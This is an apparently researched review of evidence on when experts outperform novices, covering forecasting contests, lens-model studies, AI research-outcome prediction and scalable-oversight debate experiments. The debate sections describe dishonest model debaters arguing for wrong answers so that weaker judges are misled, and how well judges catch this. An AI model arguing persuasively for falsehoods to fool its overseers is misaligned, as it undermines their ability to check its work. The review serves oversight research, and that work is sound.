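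Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong found an even smaller gap in *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007). They described eight real conflicts and asked people to choose, from a short list, the decision the parties had made. Experts made 106 forecasts and were right 32% of the time on average. Novices made 169 forecasts and were right 29% of the time. Random choices would have been right 28% of the time. More experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones.

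Each conflict had its own list of decisions, so no single answer could have served for all of them, and this was a tie near the level of guessing. Green's earlier *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) suggests that the decisions were at least partly predictable. Across six conflicts, people using their own judgement were right 28% of the time, while groups who acted out the parties' roles reached the real decision 64% of the time. The information needed for a better forecast was available, but expertise and careful thought were not enough to extract it.

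### Behavioural scientists and "no effect"

A constant guess did much better against behavioural scientists. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared predictions by 640 of these scientists with those of simple models in five studies. In three studies of nudges, small changes meant to influence people's choices, the simple model predicted that no nudge would have any effect. In the fourth, DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, the model drew straight lines between the three results that forecasters had already seen, assuming that workers would respond only to the rate of pay, even when the money went to charity.

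In the fifth study, psychologists estimated the probability that published findings would replicate, meaning that a repeat of the experiment would get a significant result in the same direction. The simple model assumed that every published finding was false, which gives each one a 2.5% chance of replicating by luck. The table shows the average squared error for each study. "Best possible" is Bowen's estimate of the error a forecaster would still have after making the best use of the experimental results.

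| What the scientists predicted | Scientists | Simple model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from 53 nudges | 6.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from 22 text messages | 64.24 | 4.80 | 0.11 |
| Percentage-point effects of nudges in 126 trials | 54.59 | 7.48 | 1.13 |
| Points scored in the key-pressing experiment | 49,884 | 34,639 | 727 |
| Whether psychology findings would replicate (Brier score) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

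Guessing "no effect" for every nudge was significantly more accurate than the scientists' forecasts in all three nudge studies. In the gym study, this guess was nearly as good as possible, because the true effects were all close to zero. The scientists expected the average nudge to produce 2.5 extra visits a week, but it produced about one extra visit every six weeks. Their forecasts were 2.32 visits too high on average. This overestimate contributes 2.32² = 5.4 to their squared error, almost 90% of the total. The remaining 0.64 is about 20 times the squared error of guessing "no effect".

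However, guessing "no effect" for every nudge ranks them all equally, so it can't help a gym choose among the 53. Bowen measured the error and bias of the scientists' predictions but not how well they ranked the nudges, so the scientists may have known something about which ones would work best.

Bowen also scored individual forecasts. In the key-pressing experiment, the simple model matched a typical academic, but the average of the academics' forecasts had about a third of the model's squared error. As a group, the academics knew a good deal that the model left out.

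The psychologists put the average chance of replication at 54%, while the results suggest it was about 32%. Saying 32% every time would have given an expected Brier score of about 0.22, which is lower, and so better, than the psychologists' 0.31 and the 0.25 from always saying 50%. This comparison is a little unfair to the psychologists because nobody knew the 32% beforehand. The same problem affects any comparison with a constant guess based on the answer key.

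None of these comparisons includes non-experts, but the study of 126 trials compares scientists with different amounts of experience. Those who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 1.44 percentage points less than those who had run none. The difference was not statistically significant, and even the most experienced group overestimated by 2.2 points. Bowen adds that researchers tend to study questions without obvious answers, so expertise may help less on these questions than it usually does.

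### AI forecasters and the base rate

Early language models often failed to beat a constant guess. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than guessing 50% on every question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, where frontier models were overconfident and mostly did worse than guessing the base rate.

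Newer models clearly do better. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, then collected forecasts and settled the questions in January 2026. About 29.2% of the answers were yes, so always saying no would be right 70.8% of the time, and always forecasting 29.2% would give a Brier score of 0.207. The skill column below compares each model with that constant forecast.

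| Model | Brier score | Skill | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 25% | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 20% | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The Brier scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.045, but the best model improved on the constant guess by more than twice as much as the worst. Most of the difference came from resolution, so the stronger models were better at telling which events would happen. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but scored worse overall. All five models' forecasts were too high on average, with means of 37% to 42%.

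Gemini 3 Pro worked from research that GPT-5 had gathered, so its lead reflects better judgement of the same evidence, not better research. Copies of Gemini 3 Pro also produced most of the answer key. A human check of 100 answers found four errors, and the model's score may be slightly too high if its forecasts shared the key's errors.

Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before the events, which avoids a problem that Paleka and colleagues found in several earlier question sets. When researchers write questions afterwards from news reports, the questions can reveal the answers, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. On one such set, even weak classifiers were over 80% accurate.

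Choosing only questions that have already been settled can also change the base rate. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could have been settled by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set had this flaw. A forecaster who noticed the flaw could answer those questions correctly without knowing anything about their subjects.

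Writing questions in advance doesn't remove every pattern. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. A judge who has learned this will do well on such questions with little knowledge of the institution.

### AI and human experts in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on conventional questions. In the spring, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench's market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and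 that one from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

AI had caught up in May on the other questions, which the benchmark generates from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that these questions may suit language models because forecasters can do well on them by looking up data and establishing base rates. Market questions are more often about unusual events, whose base rates are harder to find.

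Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes ForecastBench for comparing AI systems in 2026 with human forecasts from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn.

Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In August, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus summer cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Alexander judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and that general models are about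 six months behind. It is still unclear whether AI systems do as well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

In the most recent direct comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots' probability for it. A lead of 0.26 therefore means that the professionals' probability was about 0.3% higher than the bots'. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points, which means their probability was about 22% higher.

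This tie doesn't mean the questions were too easy or too unpredictable to separate forecasters, because the professionals beat Wilson's combined team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points. Some people may also still be ahead of the bots. Professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, although luck affects individual places more than team averages.

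## Predictable cues and feedback: where human experts outperform novices

Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors often perform poorly despite years of experience. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traced much of this difference to the tasks. Decision researchers, who thought experts were badly flawed, had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge behaviour, while cognitive scientists, who thought highly of experts, had mostly studied fields such as physics, where what experts judge doesn't change. Shanteau argued that competence also takes knowledge, suitable personality traits, thinking skills and good strategies, but that none of these is enough if the task is unsuitable.

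The table gives the main task characteristics on Shanteau's list, with some of the professions on each side.

| | Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | Astronomers, soil judges, grain inspectors, accountants, insurance analysts | Psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, admissions officers, intelligence analysts |
| What they judge | Things, which stay the same | Behaviour, which changes |
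| Outcomes | More predictable | Less predictable |
| Cases | Similar ones recur | Each is unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Method | Objective analysis, in separate parts | Subjective analysis of the whole |

Nurses, physicians and auditors judge some tasks well and others poorly. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A job title is therefore poor evidence that someone is a strong judge of a particular question.

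### Valid cues and practice

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works. They agreed that intuition becomes skilled only when the situation contains cues that predict the outcome and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. By questioning them about particular cases, researchers identified the cues they were using. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A stock trader is in a much worse position, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

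Cues can be valid even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a game with valid cues because good players learn to recognise favourable bets, though they still lose many of those bets.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician tested these hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without handwashing between patients, and so infected them. Every new case seemed to confirm the physician's skill. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied judgement, calls such settings wicked environments.

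People can't tell by introspection whether they have met the two conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, an intuition without skill behind it can feel just as convincing as a skilled one, so asking judges how sure they are won't reveal which questions they can answer.

Results alone can also be hard to interpret. Experts may do no better than novices because the outcomes are unpredictable, or because the experts haven't learned to predict them. Simple extrapolation rules did better than Tetlock's average political expert on the same questions, so the outcomes were at least partly predictable. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless conclude from the experts' poor record that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

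### Knowing a lot and predicting poorly

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked how experts can know so much and still predict badly. Simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts do. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between the two, and the formulas did better in almost all of them, even though they used only part of the information the experts had.

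According to Hambrick (1998), Camerer and Johnson put much of the blame on configural rules, in which the meaning of one cue depends on another. An admissions officer might consider only applicants with a grade average above 3.0 and a test score above 1200. This is easier than weighing the two numbers, but it accepts someone with 3.1 and 1210 and rejects someone with perfect grades and a score of 1190.

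With configural rules, an expert can also nearly always find a plausible explanation for a particular case, since even six cues can be paired in 15 ways. Problems arise when the expert applies the same combination of cues to other cases. Experts also tended to use fewer cues than novices, and those they chose were not always closely related to the outcome.

Training helped more reliably than experience. On some clinical assessments, professionals and graduate students both beat novices, but the professionals did no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs. An oversight experiment that compared radiologists with these students might find no judge gap, but one that compared either group with untrained people would probably find one.

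*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of this research, describes selective use of cues as a hallmark of expertise. It cites a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees did better if they first read a list of everything visible in the picture, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, apparently because the list disrupted their usual way of looking. Giving all judges the same checklist therefore risks narrowing the gap between strong and weak judges by hindering the strong ones as well as helping the weak ones.

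### The lens model equation

Psychologists use Egon Brunswik's lens model to separate how much a judge knows from how much anyone could know from the cues. In one study, physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. The cues were the features of the slides, and the outcome was how long each patient survived.

The researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the judge's answers. The lens model equation then breaks down r, the correlation between the judge's answers and the outcomes:

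r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

- Re is the task's predictability, or how closely the first formula's predictions correlate with the outcomes.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, or how closely the second formula's predictions correlate with the judge's actual answers. A judge who gives similar cases different answers has a low Rs.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
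- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the judge makes good use of something that the formulas miss, such as an unlisted cue or a useful combination of cues.
- The two square roots show how much of the outcome and of the judge's answers the formulas leave unexplained.

If C is 0, the equation reduces to r = G·Re·Rs. Suppose a strong judge has G = 0.95 and Rs = 0.9, and a weak judge has 0.7 for both. The last column shows roughly how many questions each judge would need to answer to reach the usual 80% power if the two judges answer separate sets.

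| Predictability | Strong judge's r | Weak judge's r | Gap | Questions per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re = 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 56 |
| Re = 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1,200 |

The judges' skill is the same in both rows, but poor cues cut the gap between strong and weak judges to a third, and detecting that gap takes about twenty times as much effort.

The example assumes that judges match the cues equally well and are equally consistent on both kinds of question. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found some support for this in 259 tasks from 78 papers. Predictability had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08). But in the field studies, its correlation with consistency was 0.52. If poor cues also made both judges a third less consistent, the gap in the second row would shrink from 0.11 to 0.07.

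Re also depends on which cues the researcher thought to include. When Re = 0.3, a C of 0.3 would raise the strong judge's correlation from 0.26 to 0.38 and double the gap. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. Experts may notice things that the formulas leave out, although the two groups mostly faced different tasks.

Inconsistency can account for a good part of the gap between two judges. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test scores, then built a formula that imitated each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. If we replace both judges in the example with such formulas, Rs becomes 1 and the gap at Re = 0.9 falls from 0.33 to 0.225, so inconsistency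 accounted for nearly a third of the gap.

### Expertise by field

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 49 tasks from 31 studies with 1,055 participants. It left out studies that gave people feedback during the task. The table shows the average correlation between judgements and outcomes, adjusted for measurement error.

| Field | Experts | Students |
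|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.40 (6 tasks) | 0.70 (3 tasks) |
| Education | 0.62 (2 tasks) | 0.55 (2 tasks) |
| Psychology | 0.11 (4 tasks) | 0.29 (10 tasks) |
| Other | 0.68 (5 tasks) | 0.48 (11 tasks) |
| All, including medicine | 0.47 (27 tasks) | 0.46 (26 tasks) |

The judges in medicine were all experts, and they averaged 0.53 over ten tasks. Overall, experts and students tied, though students were ahead in business and psychology. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people who started out as experts were no more accurate than novices, although they were more consistent once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks.

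These figures are weak evidence about expertise, because experts and students mostly judged different things. In business, the students' tasks were more predictable (Re = 0.79) than the experts' (0.62). Before the adjustment for measurement error, the students' correlation was 0.63 and the experts' was 0.36. If the experts' tasks had been as predictable as the students', and their correlation had risen in proportion, it would have been about 0.46, closing over a third of the gap. The adjustment also cut the experts' lead in education from 0.24 to 0.07.

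The psychology experts, by contrast, had fairly predictable tasks (Re = 0.80) and were consistent (Rs = 0.85), but their matching (G) was only 0.17 because they steadily gave the cues the wrong weights. With G = 0.95, their judgments would have had a correlation of about 0.65 with the outcomes. We would expect this pattern if valid cues exist but experts haven't learned them. However, the evidence comes from only four tasks, and a formula with many cues and few cases can make a task look more predictable than it is.

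Kaufmann and colleagues name only one study that gave experts and students the same tasks, the weather study by Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.96 with the actual temperature, but only 0.74 with rainfall over 12 hours and 0.71 over 24 hours. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. The forecasters did about as well as a linear formula.

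Good cues do not guarantee a gap between strong and weak judges, because if everyone has already learned to use them, better cues raise everyone's score. Similarly, Spence and Brucks found that expertise helps less when a problem is well structured. The weather study may also explain the experts' lead in the table's "other" row, since four of the experts' five tasks in that row appear to have been these weather forecasts. The students made the same forecasts but also had harder tasks, such as predicting how objects would move, where their correlation was 0.15.

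Karelaia and Hogarth looked at 163 tasks in which people practised for an average of 103 trials. The correlation between their judgments and the outcome rose by 0.18 on average. People improved more when they were told how the cues relate to the outcome, but there was no sign that they learned more from being told the right answer after each case. A hundred trials is very little compared with the thousands of hours that Larrick and Feiler say expertise usually takes, so professionals may still learn something from outcomes over a career, though probably slowly.

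### Cues that experts have not learned

Training a model on past outcomes and testing it on new cases can show whether a question has valid cues. If the model outperforms the experts, such cues exist. A model's failure doesn't rule them out, because a better model might succeed.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a system that read descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers. They then tested the system on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. It was right on 77% of them.

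To compare with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs on a topic they knew, taking about nine minutes per pair.

| Who predicted the 45 NLP pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 64.4% |

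The majority vote was no more accurate than a coin toss. The 60% figure overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs. The experts also agreed with one another only a little more than they would have by guessing. A typical expert sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, and each person in a group of five guessing at random would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

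Forty-five pairs are too few to tell how good the experts were. The system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22. If their errors were unrelated, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The larger test set gives much better evidence that valid cues exist, but no experts attempted it.

Some of those cues may have little to do with the quality of an idea. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of features that might predict the winner, such as greater specialisation. The system's accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where a feature pointed to the wrong idea, compared with 81.3% where it pointed to the right one. The system therefore didn't rely on any one of these features alone, though it may have combined several. It was right on 63.6% of the 33 pairs that compared an unpublished idea with an existing method, but that sample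 is also too small to rule out luck.

If the cues are real, researchers may have missed them because they see too few outcomes. The unpublished ideas took an average of 103 hours to test. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year would see about 19 results. Researchers read about many more, but they learn those results before they have made a prediction. Some of the cues researchers use may also be misleading. The experts were often wrong when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one.

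### A small model and a score of 20%

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on pairs of NLP ideas from public leaderboards. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

The scoring rule explains why the model scored only 20% on a question with two options. The model saw each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and got credit only if it picked the better idea both times. Tossing a coin each time would score 25% on average. A model that always picked the first idea would score 0%, and one that guessed at random but picked the same idea both times would average 50%. So a model could score 20% by picking by position on 60% of pairs and guessing consistently on the other 40%.

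Up to 30 points of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to ignore the order. The remaining 27 must have come from some knowledge of which ideas win. Wen and colleagues used the same rule for models, so their system's 64.4% probably understates its lead over the experts, who gave one verdict per pair. The rule also casts doubt on their statement that untrained models did no better than guessing. Untrained GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, but if its answer changed with the order on 20% of pairs, it would have been right about 62% of the time with one verdict per pair.

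Mule and colleagues also grouped the pairs by how far apart the two results were. The trained model was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the others. GPT-5 was right on 62% of the closest pairs and 56% of those furthest apart. A judge using the right cues should find large differences easier to predict, so GPT-5 was probably relying on something else.

The small model's advantage did not extend beyond NLP. On pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The NLP test was also easier than real forecasting, because its ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. Most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the largest differences. Newness is a valid cue on a leaderboard, where later methods tend to be better, but it doesn't help someone choose between two new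 ideas.

### Which conditions apply to AI judges

Some of the conditions for human expertise describe the question, and others describe how people learn.

| Condition | What it depends on | Does it apply to AI judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Cues predict the outcome | The question | Yes |
| Someone has recorded the outcomes accurately | The question | Yes, if the judge has to learn from outcomes |
| Similar cases recur | Mostly the question | Yes, but the cases can come from many people's work |
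| Feedback comes quickly | How people learn | No, old results will do if the cues haven't changed |
| Years of practice | How people learn | No, training can use thousands of cases at once |
| Consistent judgement | The judge | Yes, though the causes differ |

Training can't help an AI judge predict an outcome that has no valid cues. But if human experts tied with novices on a question only because the experts had seen too few cases, the question may still separate strong AI judges from weak ones. A tie between human experts and novices is therefore weak evidence that AI judges will tie too.

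Training can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker judges. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, on the same pairs. Before training, it scored 45.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. Afterwards, they scored 53.7% and 77.0%. The gap grew from 7 points to 23, so testing only untrained judges would have missed most of it. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more about recent research.

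AI judges may also need a different kind of feedback than people do. People in the studies Karelaia and Hogarth collected learned from information about how the cues work, but apparently not from outcomes alone. GPT-4.1 improved greatly when trained on outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues also trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that had led to the right answer, it scored 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right. This result doesn't show whether good explanations from experts would help.

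General skill can matter too, not only practice. In Grewenig and colleagues' study of support for school spending, economists who specialised in education forecast little better than other economists, although both groups beat the public. Almost half of the economists said they had reasoned their way to a forecast, while 57% of the non-experts relied on intuition. A model that reasons well might also be a strong judge in a field where it has no special training.

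Misleading feedback is a danger for AI judges too. Suppose a funder uses an AI judge to decide which research ideas to test, then trains the judge on the results. The funder will learn which chosen ideas failed, but not which rejected ideas would have worked. If the judge underrates simple ideas, the funder will test few of them, and the training data will contain little to correct the error. Testing a random sample of rejected ideas would help, though each test would take about 100 hours.

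## Hidden information or harder reasoning: what debate experiments show

A weak judge can do worse than a strong one because it lacks a fact, or because it has every fact but can't follow the reasoning. For example, someone who hasn't read a story can't say why the captain left the ship, while someone who has a computer program's full code may still be unable to work out what it prints.

A debater can help a judge who hasn't read the story by quoting the sentence in which the captain explains the decision, because the judge then knows what a reader knows. Quoting a line of the program doesn't help, because the judge can already see the program. A debater can still help by naming an input on which the program fails, so that the judge has one case to trace instead of thousands to search. This works only if the judge can trace that case correctly.

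A small calculation shows what a hidden text does to the judge gap. Suppose judges choose between two answers and can only guess without the text. After seeing the decisive passage, a judge is right with probability k, and debaters show that passage in a share d of debates. The judge's accuracy after debate is then

0.5 + d(k − 0.5).

If d = 0.7, a strong judge with k = 0.95 scores 81.5% and a weak judge with k = 0.75 scores 67.5%. Both score 50% without the debate, so the debate creates a 14-point gap. With the full text, the gap would be 20 points.

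Researchers can also measure the two deficits separately. They can test one judge with and without the text to see how much the text helps, because the judge's skill stays the same. They can measure the difference in skill by comparing two judges who both have the text.

### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The debaters knew the story, and the judges had not read it in full.

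The first results showed that debate doesn't automatically help a judge who lacks the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew the story to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make other people significantly better at choosing between the answers. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

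Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got better results with hired human debaters, some from a university debating team. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and needed less information. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where nobody rebuts a persuasive case for the wrong answer. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

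Debate between models began to help judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched it. Debate improved the accuracy of both human and model judges, and more persuasive debaters improved it further.

Most of that benefit may have come from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which later reviewed these results, points out that judges did even better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate did not help, which suggests judges gained little from seeing debaters expose each other's mistakes. A supervisor of a very capable AI system may have no software that can check its claims so easily.

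Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report figures for easy and hard questions. In double consultancy, the judge reads one-sided cases from two consultants who do not respond to each other.

| Procedure | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
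| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. A second one-sided case accounts for nearly all of that lead on easy questions and 5.3 points of it on hard ones. Rebuttals may not explain the rest, because judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

### The same judges with nothing hidden

A reading test makes the judge weaker artificially, by taking away the text. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether debate also helps when the judge is simply less capable. They used nine question sets and took 128 questions from each:

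- In three sets, debaters could see and quote a text that the judge could not see.
- In five sets, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the debaters and the judge had the same information.
- The last set combined text with images, which the debaters and the judge could all see.

The debaters were instances of Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models served as judges. The table compares debate with direct answering, in which the judge answers alone, without the hidden text.

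| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

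Debate helped three of the four judges on questions where the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, but only one judge on questions without a text. Every judge still did best on the hidden-text questions when it was given the text itself, so the debates conveyed only part of what the text contained. Stronger debaters also raised accuracy more on the hidden-text questions, probably because the judge depended on them for evidence.

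All four models judged the same question sets, so the results also show how debate changed the gap between judges. When nothing was hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 better and Gemma 7B worse, so the gap between them grew. Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, also lost accuracy, so its lead over GPT-3.5 shrank. When a text was hidden, the three stronger judges improved and Gemma 7B did not. This fits the calculation above if Gemma 7B had a low k, meaning it could make little use of a decisive passage even when it saw one. Kenton and colleagues likewise suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates.

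Gemini Pro 1.5 probably lost accuracy for a different reason. It was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no knowledge or skill that it lacked. Kenton and colleagues add that developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. Training them to judge might change the results.

To see what goes wrong when no information is hidden from the judge, the researchers read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic questions, which state some facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask what follows from them. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these 12. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

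The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge's error was a mistake in logic in only one of these debates, while six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater could interpret to suit the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues picked only debates that the judge had got wrong, so the sample shows what the errors look like but not how common they are.

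Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. Judges found these consultants about equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, though somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right.

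### Critics on code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer. One copy of the stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it, and another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees. Unlike in the usual kind of debate, neither copy has to defend an assigned position. In the study's version of consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

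The table gives the change in macro-F1 when debate replaces consultancy, in points of 0.01. Macro-F1 weighs correct and incorrect answers equally. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict, rather than summarising the debaters' claims.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
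|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The two small changes rule out gains of more than roughly 3 to 5 points, but smaller gains are still possible.

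In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did when the judge saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so the judge had little to gain from listening to it. Those judges also stopped checking once a critic had given an opinion.

The useful critics gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail. In these pairings, debate lowered the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 points and left the share of right answers they rejected about the same. Some of what looks like weak reasoning is therefore partly difficulty finding flaws that the judge can follow once someone points them out.

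Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference for one pair of Qwen models and lowered the score by 5.6 points for the other.

Elasky and colleagues present their two conditions as a hypothesis, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. All three successful pairings had both a better critic and a judge who checked, while the two failed pairings had neither, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough without the other. The successful pairings also included the most capable models, so general ability might explain the result just as well.

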